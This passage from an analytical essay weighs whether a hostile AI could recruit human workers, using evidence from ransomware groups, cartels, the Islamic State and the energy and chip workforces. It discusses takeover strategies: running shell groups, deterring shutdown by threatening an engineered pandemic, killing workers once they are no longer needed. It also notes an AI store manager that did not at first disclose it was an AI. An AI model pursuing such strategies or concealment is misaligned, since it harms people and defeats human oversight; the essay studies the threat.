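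By May 2024 the agency counted 69 active affiliates, and the average monthly number of LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The fall from 194 affiliates to 69 may overstate the loss, because the first number seems to include everyone police identified up to the raid, some of whom may already have been inactive, and the second covers less than three months. The drop in attacks is probably the better measure, though it also comes from the agency that carried out the operation.

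BleepingComputer described a mass exodus of affiliates who had lost trust in the leadership. They had reason to leave, because police now had their aliases and LockBit had failed to protect its own records. The agency also published evidence that the group's leader lied when he apologized for an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022 and said he had expelled the affiliate responsible. The affiliate stayed until the raid and built 127 attacks. The leader was lying to the public, though, and may have reassured some affiliates that he would stand by them.

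LockBit reopened within days, but the people it attracted seem to have been less experienced. In May 2025 someone hacked its management panel and published the database. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, found 75 user accounts. Administrators had labeled 62 of them "newbie" and five "verified". Judging by the usernames, at least seven belonged to people who had been members before the police operation. LockBit had also begun inviting people to a cheaper affiliate program, for $777, to find talent. If the leaked panel mostly served that program, it would overstate the share of beginners in the whole group.

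The group's revenue fell by almost 80% in 2024, according to a Chainalysis estimate that Castaño and colleagues cite. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranked it first by number of victims in 2024 and 35th in 2025. It recovered for a time and then lost ground in every quarter of 2026. In Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), researchers suggest that affiliates who had moved to rival groups formed new partnerships and chose not to return.

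So LockBit still had recruits after the police operation, but they were worse at the job. A hostile AI that lost its workers' trust might likewise still fill its vacancies with beginners, who could move boxes but not repair turbines.

### More groups with shorter lives

The number of ransomware groups has grown quickly. *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*, from the security firm Check Point, reports 51 active groups in the first quarter of 2024 and a peak of 85 before the market consolidated in early 2026. Check Point then found 91 active groups in the second quarter of 2026 and 117 in the third, when the groups named 2,830 victims, the most on record.

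Another firm, Black Kite, uses a different method and counted 146 active groups in June 2026, up from 105 a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026) reports that 61 of them appeared in 2026 alone. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the same 61 appeared in the twelve months ending in March 2026. The second period fits better with Black Kite's statement that just over one new group appeared each week.

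Black Kite put the average lifespan of an active group at 4.9 months, down from over a year in 2024. If this is the average age of the groups operating now, the arrival of many new groups would lower it even if the old ones didn't close any sooner. For example, adding ten one-month-old groups to ten 12-month-old groups lowers the average age from 12 months to 6.5.

Check Point's figures allow a rough estimate of how often ransomware groups disappear. Of the 117 groups active in the third quarter of 2026, 51 had named no victims in the second. The other 66 were active in both quarters, so 25 of the second quarter's 91 groups, or 27%, named no victims in the third. If every group had a 27% chance of stopping each quarter, the average group would last about eleven months. The true average would be somewhat longer because a few silent groups start again, as nine of the 51 had.

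Some groups barely get started. Orova appeared in July 2026, named 35 victims in August and only two in September.

These groups are multiplying, but total ransom payments have not grown much. Chainalysis estimated that victims paid $820 million in 2025, down 8% from $892 million in 2024. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and the 2025 total may also rise, perhaps to more than $900 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The share of victims who paid fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, though a later report of Chainalysis's figures gives 28% for 2025.

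Ransomware groups earn very unequal amounts. ITPro's *The biggest change in ransomware* (2026) cites an estimate that Qilin made about $193 million between July 2025 and March 2026, when it was the largest group for much of the time. Most small groups must be competing for much less.

### Workers who outlast their employers

When a large ransomware group closes, its affiliates can move to another group the same week. They need a computer, access to a victim's network and ransomware, which several groups are usually willing to supply. This makes ransomware workers more mobile than cartel gunmen, who may have to join whoever takes over their town.

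Skilled affiliates can also bargain. A Nord Security researcher said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) that the founder of The Gentlemen, a new group, appeared to have run one of Qilin's best teams until a dispute over an unpaid share. The founder lured former colleagues away by letting them keep 90% of each ransom instead of the usual 70 to 80%. The Gentlemen overtook Qilin in Nord Security's count for the third quarter of 2026.

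In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026), analysts at the security company NCC Group advise treating recent ransomware groups as new brands, since they may include experienced affiliates and developers from older groups. GuidePoint, another security firm, counted 77 groups in the third quarter of 2025, up from 49 a year earlier, and also saw more attacks that it could not link to any known group. According to ITPro's *The number of ransomware groups rockets as new, smaller players emerge*, GuidePoint's analysts thought these attacks might come from affiliates whose groups had split up, but they also gave growing distrust of the affiliate system and easier entry for newcomers as possible reasons.

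No one knows how many people work in ransomware, so the same workforce, or even a smaller one, may now be spread across more groups. A record number of victims does not prove that recruitment is growing either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups* describes a quarter in late 2025 when the number of victims rose by half while the number of groups fell. Some groups now only steal data and skip the slower step of locking the victim's files. AI is also replacing some of the labor. The Gentlemen use it to negotiate and to sort stolen files, and one hacking group has shown that an AI agent can carry out a whole break-in without a human operator.

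Exposure rarely seems to end the criminal careers of the people involved. Dyre's members moved to Trickbot, some of Conti's to Black Basta, and some of LockBit's affiliates to its rivals. These moves are good evidence for the recruitment argument's claim that a supply of skilled and willing people can survive arrests, leaks and public hatred.

As with the cartels, the evidence is less encouraging for any one employer. LockBit's former affiliates were still available for hire after 2024, but many preferred other groups. If a hostile AI became known for betraying or exposing its workers, skilled criminals would probably choose another employer that was not trying to destroy everybody.

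An AI might avoid this problem by running a dozen groups under different names, so that its workers don't see them as one employer. When one group lost its reputation, the AI could offer its members jobs in another. Ransomware leaders already do this on a small scale, and some affiliates apparently never knew that the same people ran Conti and the earlier group Ryuk. An AI could do it more easily with programmers and couriers who never meet their boss than with the staff of a power station, which stays in the same place when its owner changes names.

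## How many workers, of what skills, and who supplies the rest

In July 2021 Conti was extorting companies and hospitals around the world with 87 salaried employees and an unknown number of affiliates. It bought the electricity, computers and food it needed from people outside the group. Cartels and mafias depend on the surrounding economy in the same way. The evidence so far shows that violent employers find workers, but a hostile AI might need far more people than any of them has hired, with skills they have seldom needed.

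### How large criminal workforces are

Mexico's cartels have about 175,000 members and are together the country's fifth-largest employer, according to the Complexity Science Hub, but those members are divided among about 150 separate cartels. In the membership model, the three largest cartels have about a third of the members, and the others average roughly 800 each.

Brazil's First Capital Command, known by its Portuguese initials, PCC, is one of the largest criminal groups in the Americas. It began in the 1990s as a band of prisoners fighting for soap and toilet paper. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, it has some 40,000 members, in prison and outside, and a vast network of affiliates in nearly 30 countries. InSight Crime, which investigates organized crime in Latin America, puts the number of countries at more than 20. By a 2023 estimate, the PCC also works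 with about 60,000 outside contractors, so its contractors may outnumber its members.

| Employer | Workforce | Approximate share of the home country's population |
|---|---|---|
| Conti, salaried staff | 87 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Jalisco New Generation Cartel | 31,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| PCC, members only | 40,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| All Mexican cartels | 175,000 | 1 in 720 |

Conti, the Jalisco cartel and the PCC have each needed fewer than one person in a thousand in their home countries, and all of Mexico's cartels together about 1.4 in a thousand, so they could pass over nearly everyone who was unwilling or unsuitable. These shares are rough, because some of Conti's staff and the PCC's members live abroad, and the Jalisco figure depends on the model. They are also national averages, and a gang can employ a much larger share of one neighborhood, as the one in Chicago did.

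### Work that takes little training

Most cartel members are easy to replace because their jobs are easy to learn. Lookouts need to know their town, and growers already know how to farm. A recruit who has never held a gun can learn to use one at a camp.

Even making fentanyl, the synthetic opioid that earns the Sinaloa Cartel much of its money, can be simple. The New York Times' *Mexican cartels lure chemistry students to make fentanyl* (2024) quotes a longtime fentanyl cook: "You shake it up, mix it, dry it, wash it with acetone." When the cartel began mass-producing the drug about ten years earlier, it relied on uneducated men from the countryside who followed recipes.

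The cooks' recipes start from chemicals called precursors, which the cartel imported from China. Then China restricted exports, Mexico cracked down on imports, and the pandemic disrupted shipping. The cartel wanted to make its own precursors, which is much harder, so it looked for people who knew chemistry.

### The search for chemists

Reporters for The New York Times interviewed seven cooks, three chemistry students, two senior operatives and a recruiter, all of whom worked for the Sinaloa Cartel. The recruiter wanted students who were discreet, good at chemistry and untroubled by making a lethal drug. He asked candidates' friends, families and soccer teammates whether they might be open to the work, and he sometimes offered to pay a promising student's tuition. "Some are lazy, some aren't bright, some talk too much," he said, and after months of searching he had found three who met his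 standards.

A recruiter disguised as a janitor approached one of the students, a 19-year-old in his second year, on campus. He offered $800 up front and $800 a month, twice the average pay of chemists in legal jobs in Mexico. The student had chosen chemistry because his father had cancer, and the thought of making something that would kill people sickened him. He accepted because his family could not afford his father's treatment. A relative in the cartel persuaded another student to join with a $1,000 signing bonus. The student's mother was raising five children alone by cleaning houses 12 hours a day.

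The salary is modest despite the large wage premium. A gunman on the alleged Jalisco payroll made about $975 a month, more than the student did. The cartel seems to have hired its chemists cheaply by choosing people who had not yet started a career and whose families needed money, which is true of few licensed engineers in their forties.

None of the three students had managed to make precursors, and the recruiter said the same of everyone he had hired. One student described starting "from a blank page". The second-year student worked with three classmates and three older men who were not trained chemists, and he was afraid of causing an explosion or disappointing his bosses. The students had still been useful, because they made the fentanyl stronger.

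The Mexican government disputes the story, saying it had no evidence of such recruitment (Buttermann 2024, *Mexico's Sheinbaum denies NYT claims of chemistry students lured into fentanyl production*). The New York Times relied on anonymous criminals, but US officials gave matching accounts, and a leaked Mexican intelligence assessment from 2020 found that the cartel appeared to be recruiting chemistry professors. It is less clear how common the practice is. Chemistry professors told InSight Crime that they feared aggressive recruitment of themselves and their students, but this is weak evidence of how many people joined.

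Cartels can manage with a few experts because one good chemist can raise the output of dozens of cooks. InSight Crime found that chemists guide production and give training and recipes to the less experienced cooks who run the laboratories. Dillon (2022), in *Mexican Cartel Sponsors Chemical Degrees to Promote Fentanyl Production*, relayed intelligence reports that cartels pay for some members' chemistry degrees and that the graduates then teach other members. A few experts can't run a power station this way, because someone qualified has to be on every shift.

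### Specialists who keep their day jobs

Criminal organizations get much of their skilled labor without recruiting anyone full-time. Lawyers, accountants and bankers serve them alongside legitimate clients, and police officers and customs inspectors sell them favors while drawing a government salary. Others paid for these people's years of training, and the criminal organizations pay only for the services they use.

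Part-time help is also cheaper. Suppose a customs inspector earns $12,000 a year and would want another $6,000 to make up for the risk of prison and his moral objections. To hire him full-time, a cartel would have to pay more than $18,000. If he keeps his post and waves through a truck now and then, the cartel has to pay only a little over $6,000, because he still earns his salary. He is also more useful to the cartel at the border than anywhere else.

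Such people can handle very large sums. In 2012 HSBC admitted to American prosecutors that failures in its controls had let drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa Cartel, launder at least $881 million. In August 2025 Brazilian authorities raided a fuel and finance network they linked to the PCC, and said about 1,000 filling stations had moved 52 billion reais (around $10 billion) in four years. Most of the people who pumped the fuel and processed the payments presumably thought they had ordinary jobs.

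A hostile AI would probably need fewer of these professionals than a cartel does, since it could do much of the legal, financial and chemical thinking itself. It would still benefit from officials who could sign a permit or ignore an inspection. It could also pay an electrician for an evening's work while he kept his regular job, but keeping a power plant running would require full-time staff.

### What cartels buy from everyone else

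A cartel gunman drives a factory-made pickup, talks on a commercial phone network and often carries a rifle that an American company made. When the Zetas, a Mexican cartel, ran their own radio network around 2010, they built it from commercial radios, antennas and solar panels. Cartel members eat food that farmers grew for the general market, and they spend wages in a currency whose value depends on a central bank.

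Making the drugs also depends on legal industry. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from a University of Virginia institute, treats the international chemical trade and cartel violence as parts of one supply chain that runs from overseas chemicals through Mexican laboratories to American border crossings. It describes the cartels as still importing precursors more than a year after the students were struggling to make them.

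When some legal suppliers stopped selling precursors to a cartel, it tried to hire people to make them. By late 2024 it had failed, despite its money and its willingness to threaten people. This is a useful, though incomplete, test, because imports became scarcer but never stopped, and a cartel that could get no precursors at all might have tried harder.

Governments find it difficult to cut cartels off from other goods because the goods are ordinary. To keep pickups from criminals, sellers would have to check every buyer. A hostile AI would also use phones and trucks, but its largest purchases would be easier to spot. A data center that draws as much power as a city usually has a few high-voltage connections, which a utility could switch off without cutting power to nearby homes. An AI might get around this by building its own gas-fired power plant on site, but someone would have to keep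 delivering the gas.

### The people behind electricity, chips and data centers

The power sector employed 22.6 million people worldwide in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's count of energy jobs (IEA 2026). About 14.2 million worked in generation and 8.5 million in transmission, distribution and storage. Another 18.5 million supplied coal, oil and gas, though much of that fuel goes to vehicles and heating. Nearly a third of the generation jobs come from building new plants rather than keeping existing ones running.

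Chip manufacturing employs fewer people, but they are harder to replace. In 2023 about 236,000 people in the United States made chips or the specialized machines for making them, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). The country did only 12% of the world's front-end fabrication, the stage that turns blank silicon wafers into chips. A wider category that includes other electronic components employed 368,400 people in the country in March 2026, down from about 401,000 in 2023, according to *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce (2026 Benchmark Report)* (AMTEC, 2026).

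TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has more than 90,000 employees. If all of them lived in Taiwan, they would be about 1 in 260 of its people, nearly three times the share of Mexicans who work for cartels. Their pay and benefits average US$136,000 a year, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*.

Official figures for data centers are less exact. The US Census Bureau counted roughly 500,000 workers in 2023 in the industry that includes data centers, but many of them do office work for hosting companies. In 2021, before the boom in AI construction, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, forecast that they would need almost 2.3 million staff worldwide by 2025.

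| Workforce | People | Multiple of all Mexican cartels |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 90,000 | 0.5 |
| US chip making and its machinery | 236,000 | 1.3 |
| Data centers worldwide, forecast for 2025 | 2.3 million | 13 |
| Electricity worldwide | 22.6 million | 129 |

Many of these jobs take long training. Scientists and engineers make up 39% of the American chip fabrication workforce, and companies told a government survey that an engineer new to the industry typically needs one or two more years of training, as Karsten and Koslosky report. TSMC has registered 656,387 trade secrets in its internal system since 2013. A hostile AI might steal these secrets and might train people faster than a company can, but it would still need people who could carry out the instructions on easily damaged machines.

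More than half of energy workers are in what the IEA calls applied technical roles, such as electricians, pipefitters and power-line workers, compared with a quarter of workers in the whole economy. The agency finds that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for them, because the work is mostly manual. A cartel has plenty of manual workers and has to look for experts, while an AI would have the expertise and need skilled manual workers.

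A hostile AI would be competing for electricians whom legal employers already struggle to hire in peacetime. Around 60% of the companies in the agency's survey reported labor shortages, and in advanced economies the energy sector has 2.4 workers nearing retirement for every one under 25.

### A few thousand workers inside a working economy

A hostile AI might manage with 3,000 employees, a tenth as many as the Jalisco cartel has, if the rest of the world kept producing electricity and chips and selling them to whoever pays. The employees would only need to rent buildings, replace broken servers, guard doors and sign contracts. At $100,000 each, they would cost $300 million a year, less than twice what victims paid the ransomware group Conti in 2021. The AI could recruit in dozens of countries and hire the least scrupulous applicants.

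A hostile AI that needs human workers resembles a cartel closely enough for the cartel evidence to apply. Most of the people who kept it running would never work for it, just as car factory workers don't work for the gunmen who drive the trucks they build. These people would not have to approve of the AI, and many might not know that it was a customer.

The comparison with cartels holds only while outside suppliers keep selling to the AI. Cartels have operated in Mexico for decades, and no government has shut down an industry to cut off their supplies. A government that believed an AI intended to kill everyone would have a much stronger reason to stop sales to it, starting with electricity.

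### Staffing the economy itself

If suppliers refused to sell to the AI, it would have to employ their workers too. Karsten and Koslosky report that for every direct job in the American chip industry, an estimated 5.7 others exist at suppliers and at the businesses where chip workers spend their pay. An AI inside a working economy wouldn't need to fill those other jobs, but an AI on its own would have to find substitutes for most of the people who do them, including grocery workers.

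Chips also come from many factories. A single rack of AI servers contains more than 4,500 packaged chips, ranging from advanced processors and memory to much simpler parts (LaRocca, 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*). TSMC lists 25 major suppliers for raw materials alone, including wafers, chemicals and gases. Capturing the best factory in Taiwan would therefore not be enough to build one rack.

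No criminal organization has staffed anything like this. If a hostile AI recruited the same share of the world's population as the cartels have recruited in Mexico, one person in 720, it would have about 11 million workers, half as many as the power sector employs. Most would be young men without the necessary training.

A hostile AI would need only a fraction of the world's electricity, though. Data centers used about 1.5% of it in 2024. If staffing shrank in proportion, the AI would need about 340,000 power workers, only twice the membership of Mexico's cartels. That figure is probably too low, because a plant needs a full crew even if the AI uses little of its output, and because the factories that make chips and spare parts also need electricity. Still, it suggests that a self-supporting AI might need tens of times as many workers as a cartel has, rather than the hundreds of times that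 the worldwide totals imply.

The nearest precedents are conquering states. In the summer of 1944 more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, about a quarter of its workforce, many of them in arms factories. Germany had an army of millions to round them up, and most of its own people kept working without being rounded up. It also took over functioning governments, police forces and ration offices in the countries it occupied. An AI could use similar means if it controlled a state, but not if all it had was stolen money and a few thousand employees.

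Crews in occupied countries also kept their power stations running. Shutting one down to hurt the occupier would have cut off hospitals and their own families' homes, so most crews had a reason to keep working besides pay or loyalty. A hostile AI that drew its electricity from the same grid as everyone else could benefit in the same way, unless the crew could disconnect the AI's data centers and keep supplying the town.

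## Whether people could trust an employer hostile to everyone

A power-station crew in an occupied country could expect the war to end and ordinary life to go on. Cartel members have a similar assurance. The cartel threatens rivals, victims and defectors, but a lookout who does his job and keeps quiet can usually expect his weekly wages, and there are shops where he can spend them. The comparison between cartels and a hostile AI is weakest here, because an AI that meant to kill or subjugate people in general might do the same to its own workers once it could manage without them.

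The AI's hostility to everyone lowers the value of both sides of the participation condition, because people who refuse the job would be in danger too. An electrician's wages from the AI are worth less if he may not live to spend them, but so are the pension and license that would normally keep him in legal work. People would be more deterred if they believed the AI's employees were in more danger than everyone else, for example because employees knew how to shut down its power plant.

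### What makes a promise believable

Economists call a promise a credible commitment if whoever makes it will still have a reason to keep it when the time comes. A cartel has two reasons to keep its promises to its gunmen, because it needs them again next month and cheating them would put off new recruits. Both reasons depend on the cartel needing people in the future.

Suppose an AI offers to pay a turbine operator $100,000 at the end of each year. He could earn $50,000 a year in legal work, and his work is worth $300,000 a year to the AI. If the AI ever fails to pay, he will leave and nobody will replace him. He learns that the AI will need people for exactly five more years, after which robots will do the job.

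At the end of the fifth year, the AI gains nothing by paying him, so he should expect to work that year for free. He therefore plans to quit after the fourth, but that makes the fourth year the last, and the AI has no reason to pay him for it either. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first years, so he turns the job down. He gives up $250,000 in extra pay over the five years, and the AI gives up $1 million.

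Now suppose nobody knows the end date, and each year there is an 80% chance that the AI will need him for another. It still needs him for five years on average. If it cheats him this year, it saves $100,000 but loses an average of four more years of his work, each worth $200,000 after his pay. That expected loss is $800,000, so the AI pays him.

Few real workers would reason backward through five steps. The operator would more likely ask to be paid each week in advance and leave well before the end. The AI would owe him nothing, and it would lose less than $2,000 if he disappeared with a week's wages.

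Weekly pay can't protect his life, though. Suppose he thinks that staying to the end adds a 20% chance that the AI will kill him, and he prices risk at $500,000 per expected death, like the technician in an earlier example. He would want $100,000 to accept that danger, which is less than the extra $250,000 he would earn. At 60% he would want $300,000, so he would refuse. He would probably refuse at a much lower risk than that, because few people accept large risks at the rate they charge for small ones.

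If the whole crew planned to leave in the fourth year, the AI might lock the doors in the third. Workers who foresaw this would leave even earlier.

The AI could protect its reputation for a while by dismissing its workers in stages. While it still needed engineers, it would have a reason to treat departing couriers well, because the engineers would be watching. That reason would be gone by the time it dismissed the last engineers.

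Other AIs might also be watching how a hostile AI treats humans. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that AIs should be able to own property. He thinks they would then hesitate to take everything from humans, because the weaker AIs would realize that they could be next. Filan, the interviewer, objects that AIs might cut out only those who no longer produce anything. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs wouldn't want that rule, because they would expect to become useless themselves eventually. His argument works only if there are several AIs with different abilities and progress continues. If all the AIs were copies of one system, none of them would need reassurance.

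### Trade or theft

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, modeled an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people produce. His example is zinc for making paperclips. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and Thompson, an economist, asks when it would do something short of taking everything. He goes through four situations, each worse for humans than the one before:

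- Governments can punish the AI. It trades, as long as punishing it costs people less than the theft would.
- The AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI. It takes only part of what they have, so that they stay.
- There is one dominant AI and no escape. It taxes people lightly enough that they keep working.
- The AI will deal with people only once. They produce just enough to live on until it pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

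In the third situation, the AI taxes people instead of taking everything if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where *S* is what it gets by taking everything this year, *s* is the little it can take each year afterward from people who have lost the incentive to work, and *T* is a year's tax. The discount factor *δ* measures how much next year's takings are worth to it compared with this year's. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes people when *δ* is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would probably rule as a "rational autocrat".

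This result depends on people producing something the AI wants year after year. If the AI is building replacements for them, *δ* must also include the chance that it will still need people next year. Even a perfectly patient AI that expects a 40% chance of becoming self-sufficient within a year has an effective *δ* of 0.6, and it takes everything. If it knows it will need people for exactly five years, it does best by collecting 40 in each of the first four years and taking 100 in the fifth.

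The fourth situation is closer to a worker's choice, but Thompson treats humanity as a single player that can withhold its labor, whereas real workers would each decide for themselves. Thompson also assumes the payoffs, which leave out an obvious motive for the AI to kill people, which is to keep them from switching it off.

Thompson also suggests that an AI might limit itself, for example by capping its share, so that people would produce more. Historically, rulers who did this often faced a parliament or other body that could hold them to it. An AI stronger than everyone would face no such body. An AI that still needed human workers would be weaker, and could leave their wages with a bank that both sides trusted, but it couldn't guarantee their survival this way.

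### Why people might accept anyway

Many workers may not look five years ahead. Teenage gang members already accept low pay for a high risk of death, and a man whose children are hungry this winter cares little about what his employer will do later. Payment in advance suits such people, and it also works between governments. Carl Shulman told Patel that an AI bargaining with a lagging country could hand over things with "verifiable immediate benefits", which would partly make up for the lack of trust.

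Others may not believe the threat. Even if they know the AI has harmed someone, they may think it will stop there. In his post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky expected that people might see an AI headquarters gathering resources and doing some unethical things while the full scale of the threat remained unclear. He also reported hearing fairly often that it might be fine, or even good, if AIs defeated humanity. A few people who hold that view might work for the AI without expecting to benefit.

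The AI could also offer to spare its helpers. Shulman pointed out that keeping humanity alive, or treating its collaborators better, would take few of a victorious AI's resources, so the promise is "not totally unbelievable". He added that it would be hard for anyone to know whether the promise was true.

A worker might accept even if he thought the promise was probably false. Suppose he gives the AI an even chance of winning. If it wins, he expects 10% of ordinary people to survive and 30% of its helpers. Joining raises his own chance of survival by 10 percentage points. At $500,000 per expected death, that is worth $50,000 to him. But he has no way to find out whether the AI would instead kill all its helpers because they know too much. If he thinks it would, joining lowers his chance by 5 points, a loss of $25,000.

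Shulman compared this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local people who resented it, and the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies after the conquest. The example supports both sides. People did join a powerful stranger whose promises they could not check, but they were already enemies of the Aztecs and had no reason to think that the Spanish wanted to destroy everyone.

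### The Islamic State's payroll

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was hostile to nearly everyone outside it, including Shia Muslims and rival Sunni groups. Even so, it had tens of thousands of fighters, and several of its pay records have survived.

Islamic State fighters reportedly earned $400 to $1,200 a month at first, plus $50 for a wife and $25 for each child, according to TheBlaze's *Islamic State cuts soldiers salaries in half* (2016). The group halved their pay in late 2015, during heavy American-led and Russian airstrikes on its oil fields and other sources of income, International Business Times reported.

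Other documents show much lower wages. *ISIS pay scale revealed documents show salaries* describes a voucher for a man called al-Jiburi, who got a base salary of $50 a month, plus $50 for each of his two wives and $35 for each of his six children, or $360 altogether. He could also get $50 a month for any woman he held as a slave. Halving a $400 wage would leave $200, so the cut alone can't explain a base of $50. The earlier reports may have exaggerated, or the group may have paid some fighters much more than others. The records leave out bonuses for fighting at the front. Military Times' *ISIS pays its troops more if they have sex slaves* (2016) also quotes the scholars' warning that the exact pay scales remain uncertain.

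The group was still keeping a payroll when it lost Mosul in July 2017. Iraqi News reported that papers Iraqi police found there showed monthly pay of $70 for an unmarried fighter, including $40 for meals, and $256 for a man with a wife and six children. An unmarried fighter in the besieged city earned about a fourteenth as much as a gunman on the alleged Jalisco payroll.

Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, the British researcher who obtained many of the Syrian documents, warned in April 2016 that predictions of ISIS's collapse were premature (HeraldNet's *ISIS pays fighters $50 a month, with bonus for sex slaves*). ISIS held Mosul for another 15 months.

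RAND's *Foundations of the Islamic State* found that Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq deliberately paid a wage that would "draw true believers rather than opportunists". A man who joined for $70 a month probably believed in the cause, so low pay helped the group avoid recruits who would leave for a better offer. Around October 2016, Islamic State was cutting most expenses by 20%, including fighters' basic salaries, but a budget published in Islamic State Archives' *Note on conditions for marriage grant* exempted "employees' salaries". If those employees were its clerks and technicians, the group may have realized that people who worked mainly for wages would tolerate a pay cut less readily than believers.

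Nobody has a reliable count of deserters from Islamic State. The group killed members it caught trying to leave, but some left anyway. In 2015 researchers at King's College London collected public statements from 58 defectors, who complained mainly about infighting, brutality toward other Sunni Muslims, corruption and poor living conditions. The defectors chose to speak publicly and had reasons to present themselves well. Still, their complaints were largely about harm to people the group claimed to protect, and resemble the complaints of Sicilian mafiosi who defected after their own bosses turned on them.

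The Islamic State is therefore good evidence that people will fight for an employer that most of the world wants to destroy, even for very little money. But it was not hostile to its own members. It promised them a state to live in, money for their families and a reward after death, and many believed it. A hostile AI could pay similar family allowances, but it would have trouble offering its workers a cause in which they had a future.

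### People who already work for AI agents

No one is known to have taken a job from an AI they knew was hostile. AI agents have hired people in a few documented cases, all for employers that seemed harmless.

The clearest example is a shop in San Francisco. In 2026 the startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna advertised jobs online, interviewed about 20 people with its camera off, and hired two. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it did not tell them up front that an AI would be their only boss. When one applicant remarked that he couldn't see a face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face (News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026)).

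Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that by August 2026 Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so the workers never had to trust Luna to pay them.

RentAHuman, the errand site described earlier, is a less clear case because workers often can't tell whether an AI is involved. When the site launched in February 2026, an AI called Symbient offered $100 for someone to stand in a busy place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports that a human artist later paid someone in Budapest $70 to hold a similar sign, and that the site's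 founder said people post most of the jobs.

In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 job listings, nearly all from RentAHuman, as of May 31, 2026. The sites' data labeled the poster as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, but nobody can verify these labels, and the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names. About 31% of all the listings asked workers to prove their identity. Employers could therefore identify their workers more easily than workers could identify their employers.

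Pay on RentAHuman is unreliable even without a hostile employer. The site offers escrow, in which a third party holds the client's money until the worker finishes the job, and its terms make the human client responsible for whatever an agent does (Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*). But a Spanish AI researcher told El País that he was never paid for some jobs and was paid for others only after he insisted. His account held three dollars. Mehta and Deshkumar followed an Instagram page for one job and were never paid. Of 37 jobs marked as completed on the site, 35 had no recorded worker.

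Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications for 303 jobs on a site that advertised itself as a place where AIs hire people. The prospect of working for an AI evidently deterred few people. But the median pay was only $25, so applicants had little to lose, and they had no reason to fear the employer.

### Beyond ordinary policing

Police in Mexico arrest a cartel's members one by one, but governments fought the Islamic State with armies. Airstrikes cut into the money the group used to pay its fighters, and it halved pay for all of them at once.

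A hostile AI funded by stolen cryptocurrency would still need computers in physical locations, even though it would have no oil fields to bomb. Shulman noted that the number of giant server farms is limited and that people can identify them. Karnofsky thought that if the threat became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas with most of the servers. Governments might also draft electricians instead of competing with the AI to hire them, take over power plants, or close the payment networks the AI used to pay its workers.

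An attack on a data center would endanger the people who worked there. If a technician's added risk of death rose from 4% to 30% a year, he would want $150,000 a year in danger pay instead of $20,000, even if he still asked for only $5,000 per percentage point of risk. An AI with billions of dollars could still pay 1,000 such people, but many would refuse at any price.

We can only guess whether governments would act against the AI. They would have to agree that it was hostile, and some might prefer to host it. The AI might also deter them. Shulman asked whether a country would destroy the server farms after the AI had shown that it could kill most of the population with an engineered disease. In Thompson's model, people don't punish a theft when such a threat makes punishing it worse for them than the theft itself.

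It is also unclear how quickly a military campaign would work. RAND found that the Islamic State's predecessor survived a campaign that began in late 2006, although much weaker, and by 2014 the group had seized Mosul. American-led bombing began that August, and Iraq took nearly three years to win the city back. A campaign that took three years to defeat an AI would succeed only if the AI still needed human workers for that long.
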